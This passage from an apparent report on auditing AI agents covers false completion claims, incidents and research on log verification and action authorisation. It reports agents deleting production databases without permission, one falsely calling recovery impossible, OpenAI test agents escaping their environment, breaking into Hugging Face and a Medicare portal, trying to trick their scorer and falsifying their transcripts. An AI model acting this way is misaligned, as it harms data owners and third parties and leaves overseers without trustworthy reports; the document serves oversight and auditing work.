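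The rate in real sessions is much higher than in short coding experiments such as Dhuri's, where hidden tests showed that 5.3% of completion claims were false. Much of the gap may come from how unfaithfulness was counted, because the reports used to test the detector averaged almost six claims that the annotators could settle, and one unfaithful claim was enough to count against the whole report. Real tasks may also be longer and depend on servers or accounts that the agent cannot inspect. The false claims in Dhuri's experiment still resemble some of the overstated successes in real sessions, where the agent's checks had passed but the result fell short of the task.

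## Incident reports in which explanations and records were tested

Most of the coding sessions stayed inside a developer's own project. When an agent deletes a company's live data or breaks into another organisation's systems, more people need to know what it did, and some of them hold records that the agent did not write. In four incidents from 2025 and 2026, statements by the agent or its operator can be compared with at least some of those records.

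Four cases can't show how often explanations are false, and the random sample of coding sessions is a better guide to that. An incident usually becomes public because the damage was large or the victim had an audience. An agent that deletes a table and describes the deletion correctly is unlikely to make the news if a colleague restores the table in five minutes. The people who report incidents often have something at stake, such as a refund, a reputation or a possible lawsuit. The coverage is also less independent than it looks, since many articles may rely on one person's posts.

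### Replit: a recovery the agent called impossible

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the AI agent on Replit, a browser-based coding platform, to build an application. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Tom's Hardware reported that Lemkin kept the chat and published it. When he pressed the agent, it admitted that it had run database commands without permission and destroyed all the production data.

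In a post of 19 July, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also told him a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He then found that the rollback worked. The AI Incident Database, an archive of reported AI failures, reproduces the post. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but in both accounts he got the data back.

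The agent correctly reported that it had deleted data from the production database, but it was wrong about whether the data could be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, whose company held the platform's records, publicly confirmed the deletion. The agent had run the deletion commands itself. Restoring the data depended on Replit's backup systems, so the agent would have had to look up whether that was possible or try it.

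The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. But the guide described a rollback of the development environment, and this was a production database, so even a careful reader might have been unsure whether a rollback would work. Trying it showed that it did. Masad added that Replit had backups. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports his statement but still repeats the agent's false claim, describing Lemkin as having "no ability to roll back the changes".

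It remains unclear whether the agent had tried a rollback or looked for backups before it called recovery impossible. According to Fortune, Lemkin suspected that it had either made up the answer or not known about the options. The agent's logged tool calls would show what it had tried, so Replit could have answered much of this without asking the agent. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

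### PocketOS: what a confession adds

PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent had taken nine seconds to delete the company's production database and the backups stored on the same volume. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the hosting company was Railway. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent, when asked to explain itself, produced a confession listing the safety rules it had broken.

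The AI Incident Database quotes some of it. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, the test copy of the system. It had not verified this or read Railway's documentation, and it had acted on its own to fix a mismatch in credentials when it should have asked. Most of these statements have a counterpart in records that somebody ought to hold:

| What the agent wrote | What could confirm it |
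|---|---|
| It deleted a storage volume | Railway's log of the request |
| It did not ask first | The chat between the agent and its user |
| It did not read the documentation or check the volume's identifier | The tool calls in the agent's trace |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Reasoning text from just before the deletion, if anyone kept it |

Railway's log and the agent's trace would show whether the first three statements are true, without the confession. Only the guess is missing from those records. It is plausible, because an agent working on a staging problem had no obvious reason to destroy production data. But the agent described the guess afterward, when asked, and Botcrawl warned readers not to treat such an answer as a real confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* likewise advised taking the details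 "with a grain of salt", since some of them came from the chatbot.

The guess also doesn't explain why one mistaken command could do so much damage. According to The Verge, the agent had found an access token with broader permissions than PocketOS realised. VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that Railway's founder, Jake Cooper, traced the incident to an outdated part of Railway's interface, which the company had since patched. Anyone trying to prevent a repeat would start with the token's permissions and the outdated interface, and could establish both without asking the agent.

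Crane and Railway both had reasons to describe the incident in their own favor. In his post, Crane attacks an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it", and a written confession suits that argument. Railway stressed that it had recovered the data after contacting him.

### Hugging Face: two sets of partial records

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion in some detail, but the company did not know at the time whose agents they were or which model they ran on. The agents belonged to OpenAI and had escaped from an environment where OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities.

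Accounts of the intrusion commonly put it at 17,600 actions. The first disclosure mentions "more than 17,000 recorded events", and Hugging Face published a longer timeline on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces its summary, which counts about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover". noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts:

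| Day | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |
| Total | 17,613 |

The reported figure therefore matches Hugging Face's own account, but it counts only recovered actions, and the agents may have done more. Not all of these actions were attacks on Hugging Face's production systems, because 4,914 of them date from 9 and 10 July and, according to OpenAI, the agents first compromised those systems on 11 July.

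Much of the recovered material came from a third-party server that the agents had taken over and used as a base. While Hugging Face was shutting the agents out, it retrieved logs from that server and matched them with logs from its own platform. The first disclosure calls this material "the full attacker action log", whereas the later timeline refers to "some of the agent logs". The agents had administrator rights on the server, so they could have altered or deleted entries there. Hugging Face's platform logs were a better check, although the agents eventually gained administrator access to parts of its systems too.

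### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the steps:

- On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own research systems. Nothing at that point suggested a link with Hugging Face.
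- On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. When they reported this, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the intrusion.

Hugging Face also told OpenAI that it had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers, and the same storage account, in its own investigation. It is unclear when anyone at Hugging Face first noticed them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a conference talk by OpenAI, dates the first contact to 16 July rather than 17 July.

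Hugging Face had evidence of what the intruder did, and OpenAI had the traces that could identify it. The companies identified the intruder by comparing details that appeared in both sets of records. An explanation from one of the agents might have helped them do so sooner, but OpenAI would first have needed to know which of tens of thousands of agents to ask.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings in its own records. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to agents taking the same test and using a software repository as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and reports that its incident response leaders did not know about the message board.

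### What outside investigators could establish

By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI had published seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). That week, OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and had access to about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the reasoning text, and a copy of the message board.

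METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's timeline had described the intruder as "the agent".

The transcripts also changed the agents' likely motive. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test, which was consistent with the only customer content they accessed, five datasets that appeared to contain test challenges and solutions. But many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, so a solution would not have helped them. METR concluded from the agents' reasoning text and messages that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, which is also consistent with the files they stole.

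METR could not question the unreleased model that drove most of the attack. METR's account of the agents' motives rests on what they wrote while they worked rather than on later explanations. That writing is stronger evidence than the PocketOS confession because the agents were coordinating through messages and their actions followed from those messages. Reasoning text can still leave out causes of an agent's actions.

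Some of the transcripts contained false entries. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and some worked on ways to falsify the record. The agents had gained control of part of the software that executed their tool calls, so the log recorded false commands and results just as it would have recorded real ones. METR found clear signs in 96 transcripts, about 7%, that the computer had not run the command shown. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the examples METR saw were small tests, but it could not rule out other, better-hidden cases, and its search missed at least one known case. The agents showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning text.

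The investigators also depended on OpenAI for nearly everything they saw. Their first datasets were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied broader ones after they pointed this out. METR checked that the final set held the vast majority of the relevant activity, though a small part was still missing. Because there was so much material, the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". They never found out why many of the attacking agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

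OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. It also admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions. METR stands by its findings, but its independence was limited in ways that an auditor would have to disclose.

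### The Medicare portal: twelve weeks without notice

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

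OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, and it emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Apparently neither side knew what had happened for up to eight weeks, and OpenAI then knew for about four weeks before it emailed the agency. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later.

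During those twelve weeks, OpenAI held the only record that anyone had connected with the incident. The portal may have logged the agent's requests, but logs don't lead to an investigation unless someone recognises a breach in them. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an Australian inquiry will examine why government systems failed to detect the access. If OpenAI had not written, the agency might never have known to look for a breach.

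In its email, OpenAI reported that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes a later statement that the information accessed included "aggregate health statistics and internal file names". Someone who read only that statement would not learn that the agent had also written a file to a government server.

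OpenAI offered the agency a briefing and supporting evidence. The agency first had to verify that the report was genuine, and on 15 September it confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability. It reported the incident the same day to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security authority, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. This confirmation made OpenAI's account more credible, but could not show which files the AI agent had opened in June.

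To check that, investigators would need the portal's logs from the day or OpenAI's trace of the run. If the portal kept its logs for less than twelve weeks, OpenAI would hold the only detailed record of its agent's visit. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said only that evidence "currently available" showed no broader compromise of the network.

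## Tests of whether an agent's log can be checked

A trace such as OpenAI's record of the Medicare run seems a safer source than an explanation, because the harness writes it during the run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that nobody should trust a test of an agent without reading its logs. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, log analysis showed that the test had understated the agent's reliable performance by nearly 50%.

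But a harness usually runs under the control of the party whose conduct is in question. Agents that could write to their own traces have also altered them in tests, as METR found when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) tests whether someone who was not present at a run can check its log. The paper calls a log hearsay if only the harness wrote it, even if every entry is accurate.

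### Replies missing from SWE-agent's logs

SWE-agent, a widely used open-source harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. In one run, the model sent three calls in a single reply. SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model to send just one, which it did. The saved log contains neither the first reply nor the rejection. The remaining entries follow on from each other, so nothing in the log suggests a gap.

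The gap appeared in a version of SWE-agent that Dai and colleagues had not tampered with. They found it because their test environment kept its own copy of everything that passed between the harness and the model. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%), from 19 of the runs, were missing from the logs. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of these because they arrived together and 14 because they included a setting it does not accept. The researchers could not explain the other two.

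Because SWE-agent refused these calls instead of running them, its log may still list nearly everything the agent did. But an auditor may also need to know what the agent tried to do. If one of the three refused calls had been an attempt to delete a client's folder, the log would not show it. The model also received the refusal and responded to it, so the log omits part of what led to the next step.

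The other harnesses rarely had such gaps. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs with the separate copies and found 33 that would mislead a reader. SWE-agent had written 31 of them. A model's overclaims vary from run to run, but most of these omissions follow fixed rules in the harness's code. Its developers can correct the code once someone notices the problem, but nobody could have noticed it from the logs alone.

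### Sixteen frameworks without an outside check

Dai and colleagues also searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Three frameworks (Cline, moatless-tools and deepseek-harness) kept an audit log that the software only adds to, but the same software writes it. Of these, deepseek-harness also computed a checksum, a fingerprint of the log's contents. The other thirteen kept nothing similar.

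Fourteen of the sixteen agents scored zero on a stricter scale for session records. They either kept no durable record of each session or rewrote or deleted their records in normal operation. Cline and moatless-tools were among them because they treat their session records differently from their audit logs.

Claude Sonnet 5 read the code three times for each framework and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A DeepSeek model repeated the exercise and agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts, giving partial credit in the remaining case where Claude had given none. Two people checked a sample of 33 verdicts on other properties and agreed with Claude on 26, one short of the 80% standard the researchers had set in advance. They did not check the main finding, but a single counterexample in the public code would refute it.

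The audit describes what the frameworks provide by default. It excludes Claude Code, whose source code is not public. Four of the sixteen projects had five or fewer changes in the previous year. A firm could also add its own independent record, as Zhao's imaginary firm does with its mail gateway.

A hash chain would not make an agent's log complete, as Zhao's proof implies, though any framework could easily add one. Dai and colleagues had one harness, Aider, compute a hash chain over its own log, and then made it falsify the log. Aider left out the model's first reply in 14 runs, and in 14 others it added a paragraph the model had never written, claiming that the agent had rerun the whole test suite and every test had passed. The chain verified on all 28 logs because Aider had computed it from the falsified entries.

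### What readers learn from a log

A log that nobody can verify may still help a reader understand a run. To measure how much, Dai and colleagues had five harnesses (Aider, Cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) repair bugs in fourteen tasks. Eight tasks re-create failures from production systems, such as a "dry run" option that changes data anyway. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source projects. Each harness attempted each task twice, with a limit of seven minutes per attempt.

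Claude Sonnet 5 was the agent's model in the 140 primary runs. The researchers then repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran 84 more with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

For the primary runs, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also served as readers. Each received a log and two pieces of evidence that the harness had not written: the output of the failing test before the run, and the changes to the code at the end. The readers had to list the agent's steps, name the bug it worked on, say whether the agent had fixed it, and judge whether anyone had altered the log, quoting the passages that supported their answers.

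A program located each quotation in the material and labelled it by author. It counted the agent's own words as *narration*. It counted a passage from any other source as *corroborated*, including tool output that the harness had recorded, and as *witnessed* only if it came from outside the harness. In one log, a tool's output confirming that a test file had not changed counts as corroborated, while the agent's next message, which claimed that all checks had passed, counts as narration. The program treated any quotation it could not find as uncorroborated.

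| Result on the primary runs | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the bug, with the log | 91% | 74% | 81% |
| Named the bug, from the final code alone | 17% | 14% | 3% |
| Quotations that the reader called corroborated | 87% | 96% | 94% |
| Quotations that were corroborated | 69% | 41% | 48% |
| Quotations that were witnessed | 22% | 16% | 16% |

Readers who had the log also had the two independent pieces of evidence, but these do not account for Claude's success. Claude still named the bug in 91% of runs with the log but not this evidence. With the evidence but no log, Claude named the bug in 64% of runs and DeepSeek in 39%. The rates depend on who marks the answers. The table uses the majority verdict of three models, whose separate verdicts put Claude's rate with the log anywhere from 72% to 97%. Among human readers, the majority of five volunteers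 named the bug in 11 of the 14 tasks.

An auditor usually cares more about what the agent did than about the bug, and the models were worse at reporting the agent's actions. They rarely invented steps, but in a typical run they listed only 33% to 40% of the agent's distinct actions on the relevant files. An AI reader's summary may be accurate but omit most of what the agent did.

All three models also overrated their evidence. The share of quotations they called corroborated exceeded the share that were by 18 percentage points for Claude, 46 for DeepSeek and 55 for Gemini. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers predicted that Claude's gap on them would be at least 10 points, and it was 30. The program's labels seem sound, since volunteers who judged 100 of the quotations agreed with the program on 82. Its standard is also generous, because it accepts tool output as corroboration, and a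 dishonest harness could have invented that output.

The witnessed shares are low partly because the design gave readers only two independent pieces of evidence, which established what the bug was and how the code ended up. Readers had to rely on the harness's own record for everything that happened in between.

A firm that uses a model to review its agents' logs should not rely on the model's statement that a log confirms a claim, because the model may be quoting the agent's own claim as evidence for it. A program that labels each quotation by author would reveal this.

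### Altered logs

For the question about tampering, Dai and colleagues copied 115 logs from the primary runs. In each copy they removed one entry, rewrote one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one) or added one for an event that never happened. Readers saw either the original log or the altered copy, never both.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
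| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Claude performed best because it raised few false alarms. Gemini flagged more of the altered logs, but also two in five of the clean ones. Even Claude's results would be hard to use if tampering is rare. If 10 of 1,000 logs were altered, Claude would flag about 5 of them and about 51 of the 990 clean logs, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct.

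These figures apply to carefully hidden changes; a careless forger would be easier to catch. Before using the alterations, the researchers showed Claude each original beside its altered copy and asked which one was altered. At first Claude was right 84% of the time, often because of clumsy details such as a duplicated timestamp. The researchers improved their script over five rounds until Claude was right 57.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. A second judge, DeepSeek, still identified the altered copy 61% of the time, so the changes were not equally well hidden from every model.

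The readers did better with some of the logs that Aider had falsified during the run. When the researchers asked whether each log was faithful, Claude flagged all 14 logs with the invented paragraph about passing tests, and DeepSeek flagged 11. The paragraph described a test run, but the log contained no test output, and the readers could notice this mismatch. When the researchers asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

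Missing replies left no such clue. Claude labeled 7 of the 14 logs with missing replies as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14, but also 11 of 14 faithful ones. Neither model could reliably tell an incomplete log from a complete one.

### Comparing the log with a second record

A harness has to call the model and act on the computer where the agent works. Dai and colleagues put a recorder at both points. At the first, it logged every request to the model and every reply. At the second, it logged every program that started, its exit code (the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded), and every file that changed. The recorder wrote all this to a ledger outside the harness's control.

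A program then compares the log with the ledger in both directions. An entry in the ledger but not in the log is an omission. In the SWE-agent example, the ledger holds four messages and the log holds only the last two, so the program reports the first reply as missing. An entry in the log but not in the ledger is a fabrication or a rewrite. The paragraph Aider added about passing tests is an example, because the model never sent it.

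The program needs a short set of rules for each log format to separate entries from exempt text, which a harness may legitimately write itself. The rules use only the text's position in the log's structure, so rewording an entry cannot exempt it from the check.

| Test | Alterations found | Clean logs flagged as containing false entries |
|---|---|---|
| Logs that Aider falsified as it wrote them | 28 of 28 | None of 28 |
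| Held-out logs from the DeepSeek runs | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named in advance |
| Logs from the GPT-5.5 runs, with every rule fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | None of 84 |

The GPT-5.5 runs are the fairest test because the researchers committed to all the rules before the logs existed. The program reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 clean logs, and SWE-agent had in fact omitted them. To check that the rules were not too loose, the researchers compared clean logs with the ledgers of other runs, and the program flagged all 199 of them.

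The false-alarm rate on the held-out logs is less certain because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those logs. Most of the 37 early false alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the model's side of the ledger has no copy of it.

The same gap explains the more worrying of the two misses in the GPT-5.5 runs, where the altered log showed a failed test as passed. The change was in the run's last tool output, which the rules exempt. An auditor who relied on this comparison alone could miss a false result at the end of a run, which the agent's final report is likely to cite. The test program's exit code could reveal such a change, but the two-way comparison does not use it.

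The researchers later added Cline and opencode under the same rules. The program found 52 of 56 alterations and flagged none of the 56 clean logs. The count of 52 depends on how the researchers decoded opencode's database, a method they settled on after seeing the results. With the scoring script they had chosen beforehand, the count would have been 47.

They also gave a DeepSeek model the rules and asked it to add fabrications that the program would miss. None of its 65 attempts with new text succeeded, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same run did, because the program checked only whether the model had ever sent that sentence. A one-line fix let each genuine entry count only once, apart from some repeated tool outputs. It stopped all 50 attempts in the second round but also flagged 2 of 21 clean Cline logs.

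### A false result in both records

If a harness gives the model the same false information that it writes in the log, the log will agree with the ledger of model traffic. Dai and colleagues set up such a case with mini-swe-agent. Whenever a particular test failed, the harness replaced the output with a passing result before the model or the log received it. The harness made this substitution in 11 of 14 runs, and the ledger contained the same false result as the log. Checking the exit codes detected the substitution in all 11 runs and produced no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering.

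In two of the runs, the agent left the bug unfixed. Claude reported this correctly from the log alone, but when it also had the ledger, it reported both bugs as fixed. Two cases are weak evidence, but they illustrate how an accurate record of a false message can make the message more convincing. In the primary runs, the ledger changed how often readers named the bug by about two percentage points at most. Its value came from the mechanical comparison, which none of the readers had to perform.

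The comparison also cannot detect a false statement that the model really made. If an agent falsely reports that it ran all the tests, that sentence appears in both the log and the ledger, so they match. To test the claim, an auditor would have to look for the test program among the processes the recorder logged, and then check its exit code. A second record could expose many of the overclaims in agents' final reports this way, but only if someone looks up the claimed action.

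### Where a second record can be kept

In the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness could reach the outside world only through the recorder. A firm that runs an open-source coding agent on its own machines could copy this arrangement. The recorder added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needs to hold a little more data than the logs it checks, though the researchers' version was 2.8 times the size of those logs. If a vendor hosts both the harness and the model, the customer may have nowhere to put a recorder.

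The recorder also covers only one computer. It could log that an agent started a payment program and that the program ended normally, but not whether the supplier's account received the money. That evidence has to come from the bank or payment system, for instance as a signed receipt.

Whoever operates the recorder could rewrite the ledger, so Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs on the first three harnesses. Every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the later Cline and opencode runs, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. The provider's copies are also an independent check only when a different company runs the agent. They are not independent when OpenAI runs its own models as agents, as it did in the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents.

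A separate recorder can also fail. In one run, a log containing 4.5 million null characters crashed both parts of the recorder, and the researchers had to rebuild the ledger from files on disk. The recorder also could not parse some malformed tool calls that Cline had repaired, so a mismatch between the log and the ledger justifies an investigation but does not prove falsification. In six clean Cline logs, the program reported missing text because Cline had shortened long files when it saved them.

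The researchers measured the detection rates on short coding tasks, using alterations they designed themselves, usually one per log. The rates do not show how often harnesses in commercial use omit or invent entries, or whether the program would work for an agent that runs for days across several services. The researchers also designed the checks, but they released the logs, rules and predictions so that others can repeat the work.

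If a customer disputes an agent's action from last month and the firm has only the harness's log, it is too late to add a recorder, and the provider's stored calls may be the best remaining record to check the log against. Dai and colleagues collected such calls within 24 hours, so the firm would need to find out how long its provider keeps them.

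## Surveys and field data on approvals and authorisation

A recorder outside the harness can show that an agent started a payment program, but not that anyone had allowed the payment. To establish that, an auditor has to compare the details of the payment with a record of the permission.

### What makes an action authorised

Azarang sets a test for releases of AI systems. The permission must cover what the firm released, within the right scope, and come from someone entitled to give it, at the right point relative to the evidence. The same test works for a single action if the auditor also checks the action's arguments and the policy version, as Zhao does for emails.

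Suppose an agent pays £4,800 to a supplier, Harlow Ltd, at 14:10 on 12 May. Version 6 of the firm's payment policy lets department heads approve payments of up to £5,000, and Walsh, a department head, approved this one.

| Element | What the records should show | An approval that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved | Walsh was signed in to the authorisation server | The agent's own log entry that "the user agreed" |
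| With what authority | Walsh was a department head on 12 May | An approval from a trainee with the same software access |
| For which arguments | Harlow Ltd, its bank account and £4,800 | A general permission to pay invoices |
| Under which policy | Version 6 was in force | A check against version 5, which had a different limit |
| Before the action | The server logged the approval before 14:10 | An approval at 14:25 |
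| Within the period | The grant had not expired and nobody had revoked it | A grant that expired on 30 April |

These details may come from several systems. The authorisation server can confirm that Walsh signed in, but the firm's list of authorised signatories would show whether Walsh could approve the payment. The recorded order of events also depends on whether the systems' clocks agree. In Zhao's compliant email, only three seconds separate the approval from the agent's log entry. If the server's clock had run five seconds fast, the approval would have appeared to come after the email.

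### How a permission reaches the tool

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues that whether an action is allowed should be decided at the moment the agent calls a tool. A credential issued at the start of a task is too broad, because permission depends on the operation, the target and the arguments. The paper arranges the parties in five layers: the user, the operator (the organisation that configures the agent), the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tools. The operator's rules can prohibit something the user asks for, and the user may lack permission for a tool that the operator has installed.

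Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how the permission could travel. Their draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) relies on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without knowing the password. When a user delegates a task, it works like this:

1. The agent sends the user to the authorisation server, typically in a web browser.
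2. The user signs in there and approves the requested access.
3. The server returns a code. The agent proves its own identity and exchanges the code for an access token, which identifies both the agent and the user.
4. The agent presents the token to the tool, whose server uses both identities to decide whether to allow the request.
5. If the tool passes the request on to other services, it can first exchange the token for a short-lived transaction token, which carries details such as the amount and does not work for any other transaction.

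The draft forbids giving the language model access to any of these credentials, so that a malicious document cannot cause the model to reveal them.

An agent can also obtain a token on its own behalf, without a user's approval. Zhao's policy P-7 excludes such permissions, so an auditor has to check on whose behalf the server issued the token. A related draft, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), proposes that platforms hosting many agents sign a grant for each agent. The platform's signature would help identify the agent, but the auditor would still need evidence that a person approved the payment.

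When an agent delegates to a sub-agent, it should pass on only the permissions the sub-agent needs. Suppose Walsh lets the main agent pay any May invoice of up to £5,000, and the main agent needs a sub-agent to pay only Harlow's. The main agent should give the sub-agent permission to pay that invoice alone. If the main agent hands over its own token instead, the sub-agent can pay any May invoice within that limit, and the payment system's log will probably attribute the payments to the main agent.

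Tracing the permission back is harder when the tool belongs to another company. An individual draft submitted to the IETF divides the check into several questions: which program is acting, what authority it has, who delegated that authority and through how many intermediaries, and which person it ultimately acts for. The other company needs to be able to answer these questions without contacting the first company during the call. The Agent Payments Protocol partly meets this need by having the user sign a mandate, which the agent presents to the payment service as proof of what the user intended. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the protocol as an exception among current approaches because it takes steps towards a chain of authority that others can verify back to a person.

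Even an unbroken chain doesn't prove that the user wanted the action. If an agent obeys an instruction hidden in an email, its tool call may still carry the user's valid token. Surapani and colleagues therefore separate the path of authority from the path of information. The email's author had no authority over the agent but influenced what it did, and an auditor who checked only the tokens would miss that influence.

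### Confirmations and audit fields in the IETF draft

By 9 September 2026, the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with a working-group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Zhao cites version 00 as current that month. The working-group document is a work in progress and creates no legal duty, even where it says "MUST". The details here come from the July version of the original draft, the last before adoption.

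The draft requires a grant from the authorisation server to back a click in the agent's interface, because the click alone is not authorisation. The agent can ask the server to contact the user separately, for instance by phone notification, and the server makes the final decision. Kasselman and colleagues concede that the protocol they suggest for this doesn't fit well when the need for confirmation arises partway through a task. Agents often ask for confirmation at that stage, so the gap is considerable.

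The draft also requires tamper-evident audit logs. According to Kasselman and colleagues, each audit event must record at least:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the requested action and the authorisation decision
- the time and an identifier that links the event to other records
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
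- any revocation or corrective step, and its cause

A firm could log all seven and still be unable to show that Walsh approved £4,800 for Harlow. The user an agent acts for may not be the person who approved the action, and the list leaves out arguments such as the recipient and the amount. Zhao notes that, in a security guide, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, does ask firms to log these arguments. The list also omits the policy version and the grant's expiry date. Under the draft, each firm decides what its policies contain, but the policies should be versioned and open to review.

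At an IETF (2026) working-group meeting in June, Yaron Sheffer supported the work but thought it felt "more like shopping list of standards". He wanted the authors to clarify how OAuth and the group's own standards would work together. Another participant asked them to make sure the document covered chains of several agents.

### What 47 platforms record by default

To find out what platforms record without special configuration, Azarang read the documentation of 20 platforms that build and release software and 27 that host models or agents. He classified four kinds of record on each platform as default, opt-in or absent.

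| Record | Release platforms: default / opt-in / absent | Model and agent platforms: default / opt-in / absent |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved a release, and when | 13 / 2 / 5 | 8 / 5 / 14 |
| Fingerprint of the released file or model | 5 / 4 / 11 | 7 / 2 / 18 |
| Where the release came from | 0 / 6 / 14 | 11 / 3 / 13 |
| Content-based identity of the whole configuration | 0 / 0 / 20 | 0 / 2 / 25 |

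The last row covers a hash of everything that shapes an agent's behaviour, including the model version, instructions, tool definitions and settings. None of the 47 platforms recorded such a hash by default.

By default, 16 of the 27 model and agent platforms give the configuration a fixed version number or name, but that label may stay the same while the agent's behaviour changes. On Google's Vertex AI, a saved version holds the addresses of some files rather than their contents. On Vercel, a team can change which model answers requests without creating a new deployment. If Walsh tested and approved "version 7" of the payment agent, the firm may later be unable to show that the agent that paid Harlow was the one Walsh tested.

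The survey covers approvals of releases, not of individual emails or payments. Platforms vary a lot in what they record about each approval. Google's Cloud Build records the approver's account, the time, the decision and any comment. Several platforms record who requested a deployment but not who approved it. One replaces the name of the last editor each time someone edits a record, so an auditor could mistake a later editor for the approver.

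Azarang's results come from a preprint by one independent researcher and are based on the platforms' documentation, which may differ from what the platforms do. A second grading pass, done without seeing the first, agreed with it on only 16 of the 27 approval entries for model and agent platforms. The finding on configuration hashes is firmer, because the two passes agreed on 43 of 47 platforms and the second pass alone found none with such a hash by default.

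He also compared what 30 public code repositories declared about their release checks with the evidence they published, using a scale from 0 to 4:

| Level | What has to happen before a release |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | An entitled person approves, but needs no evidence |
| 2 | An automated check passes, but its result is not tied to a particular file |
| 3 | The check passes, and its result is tied to the exact file by a fingerprint |
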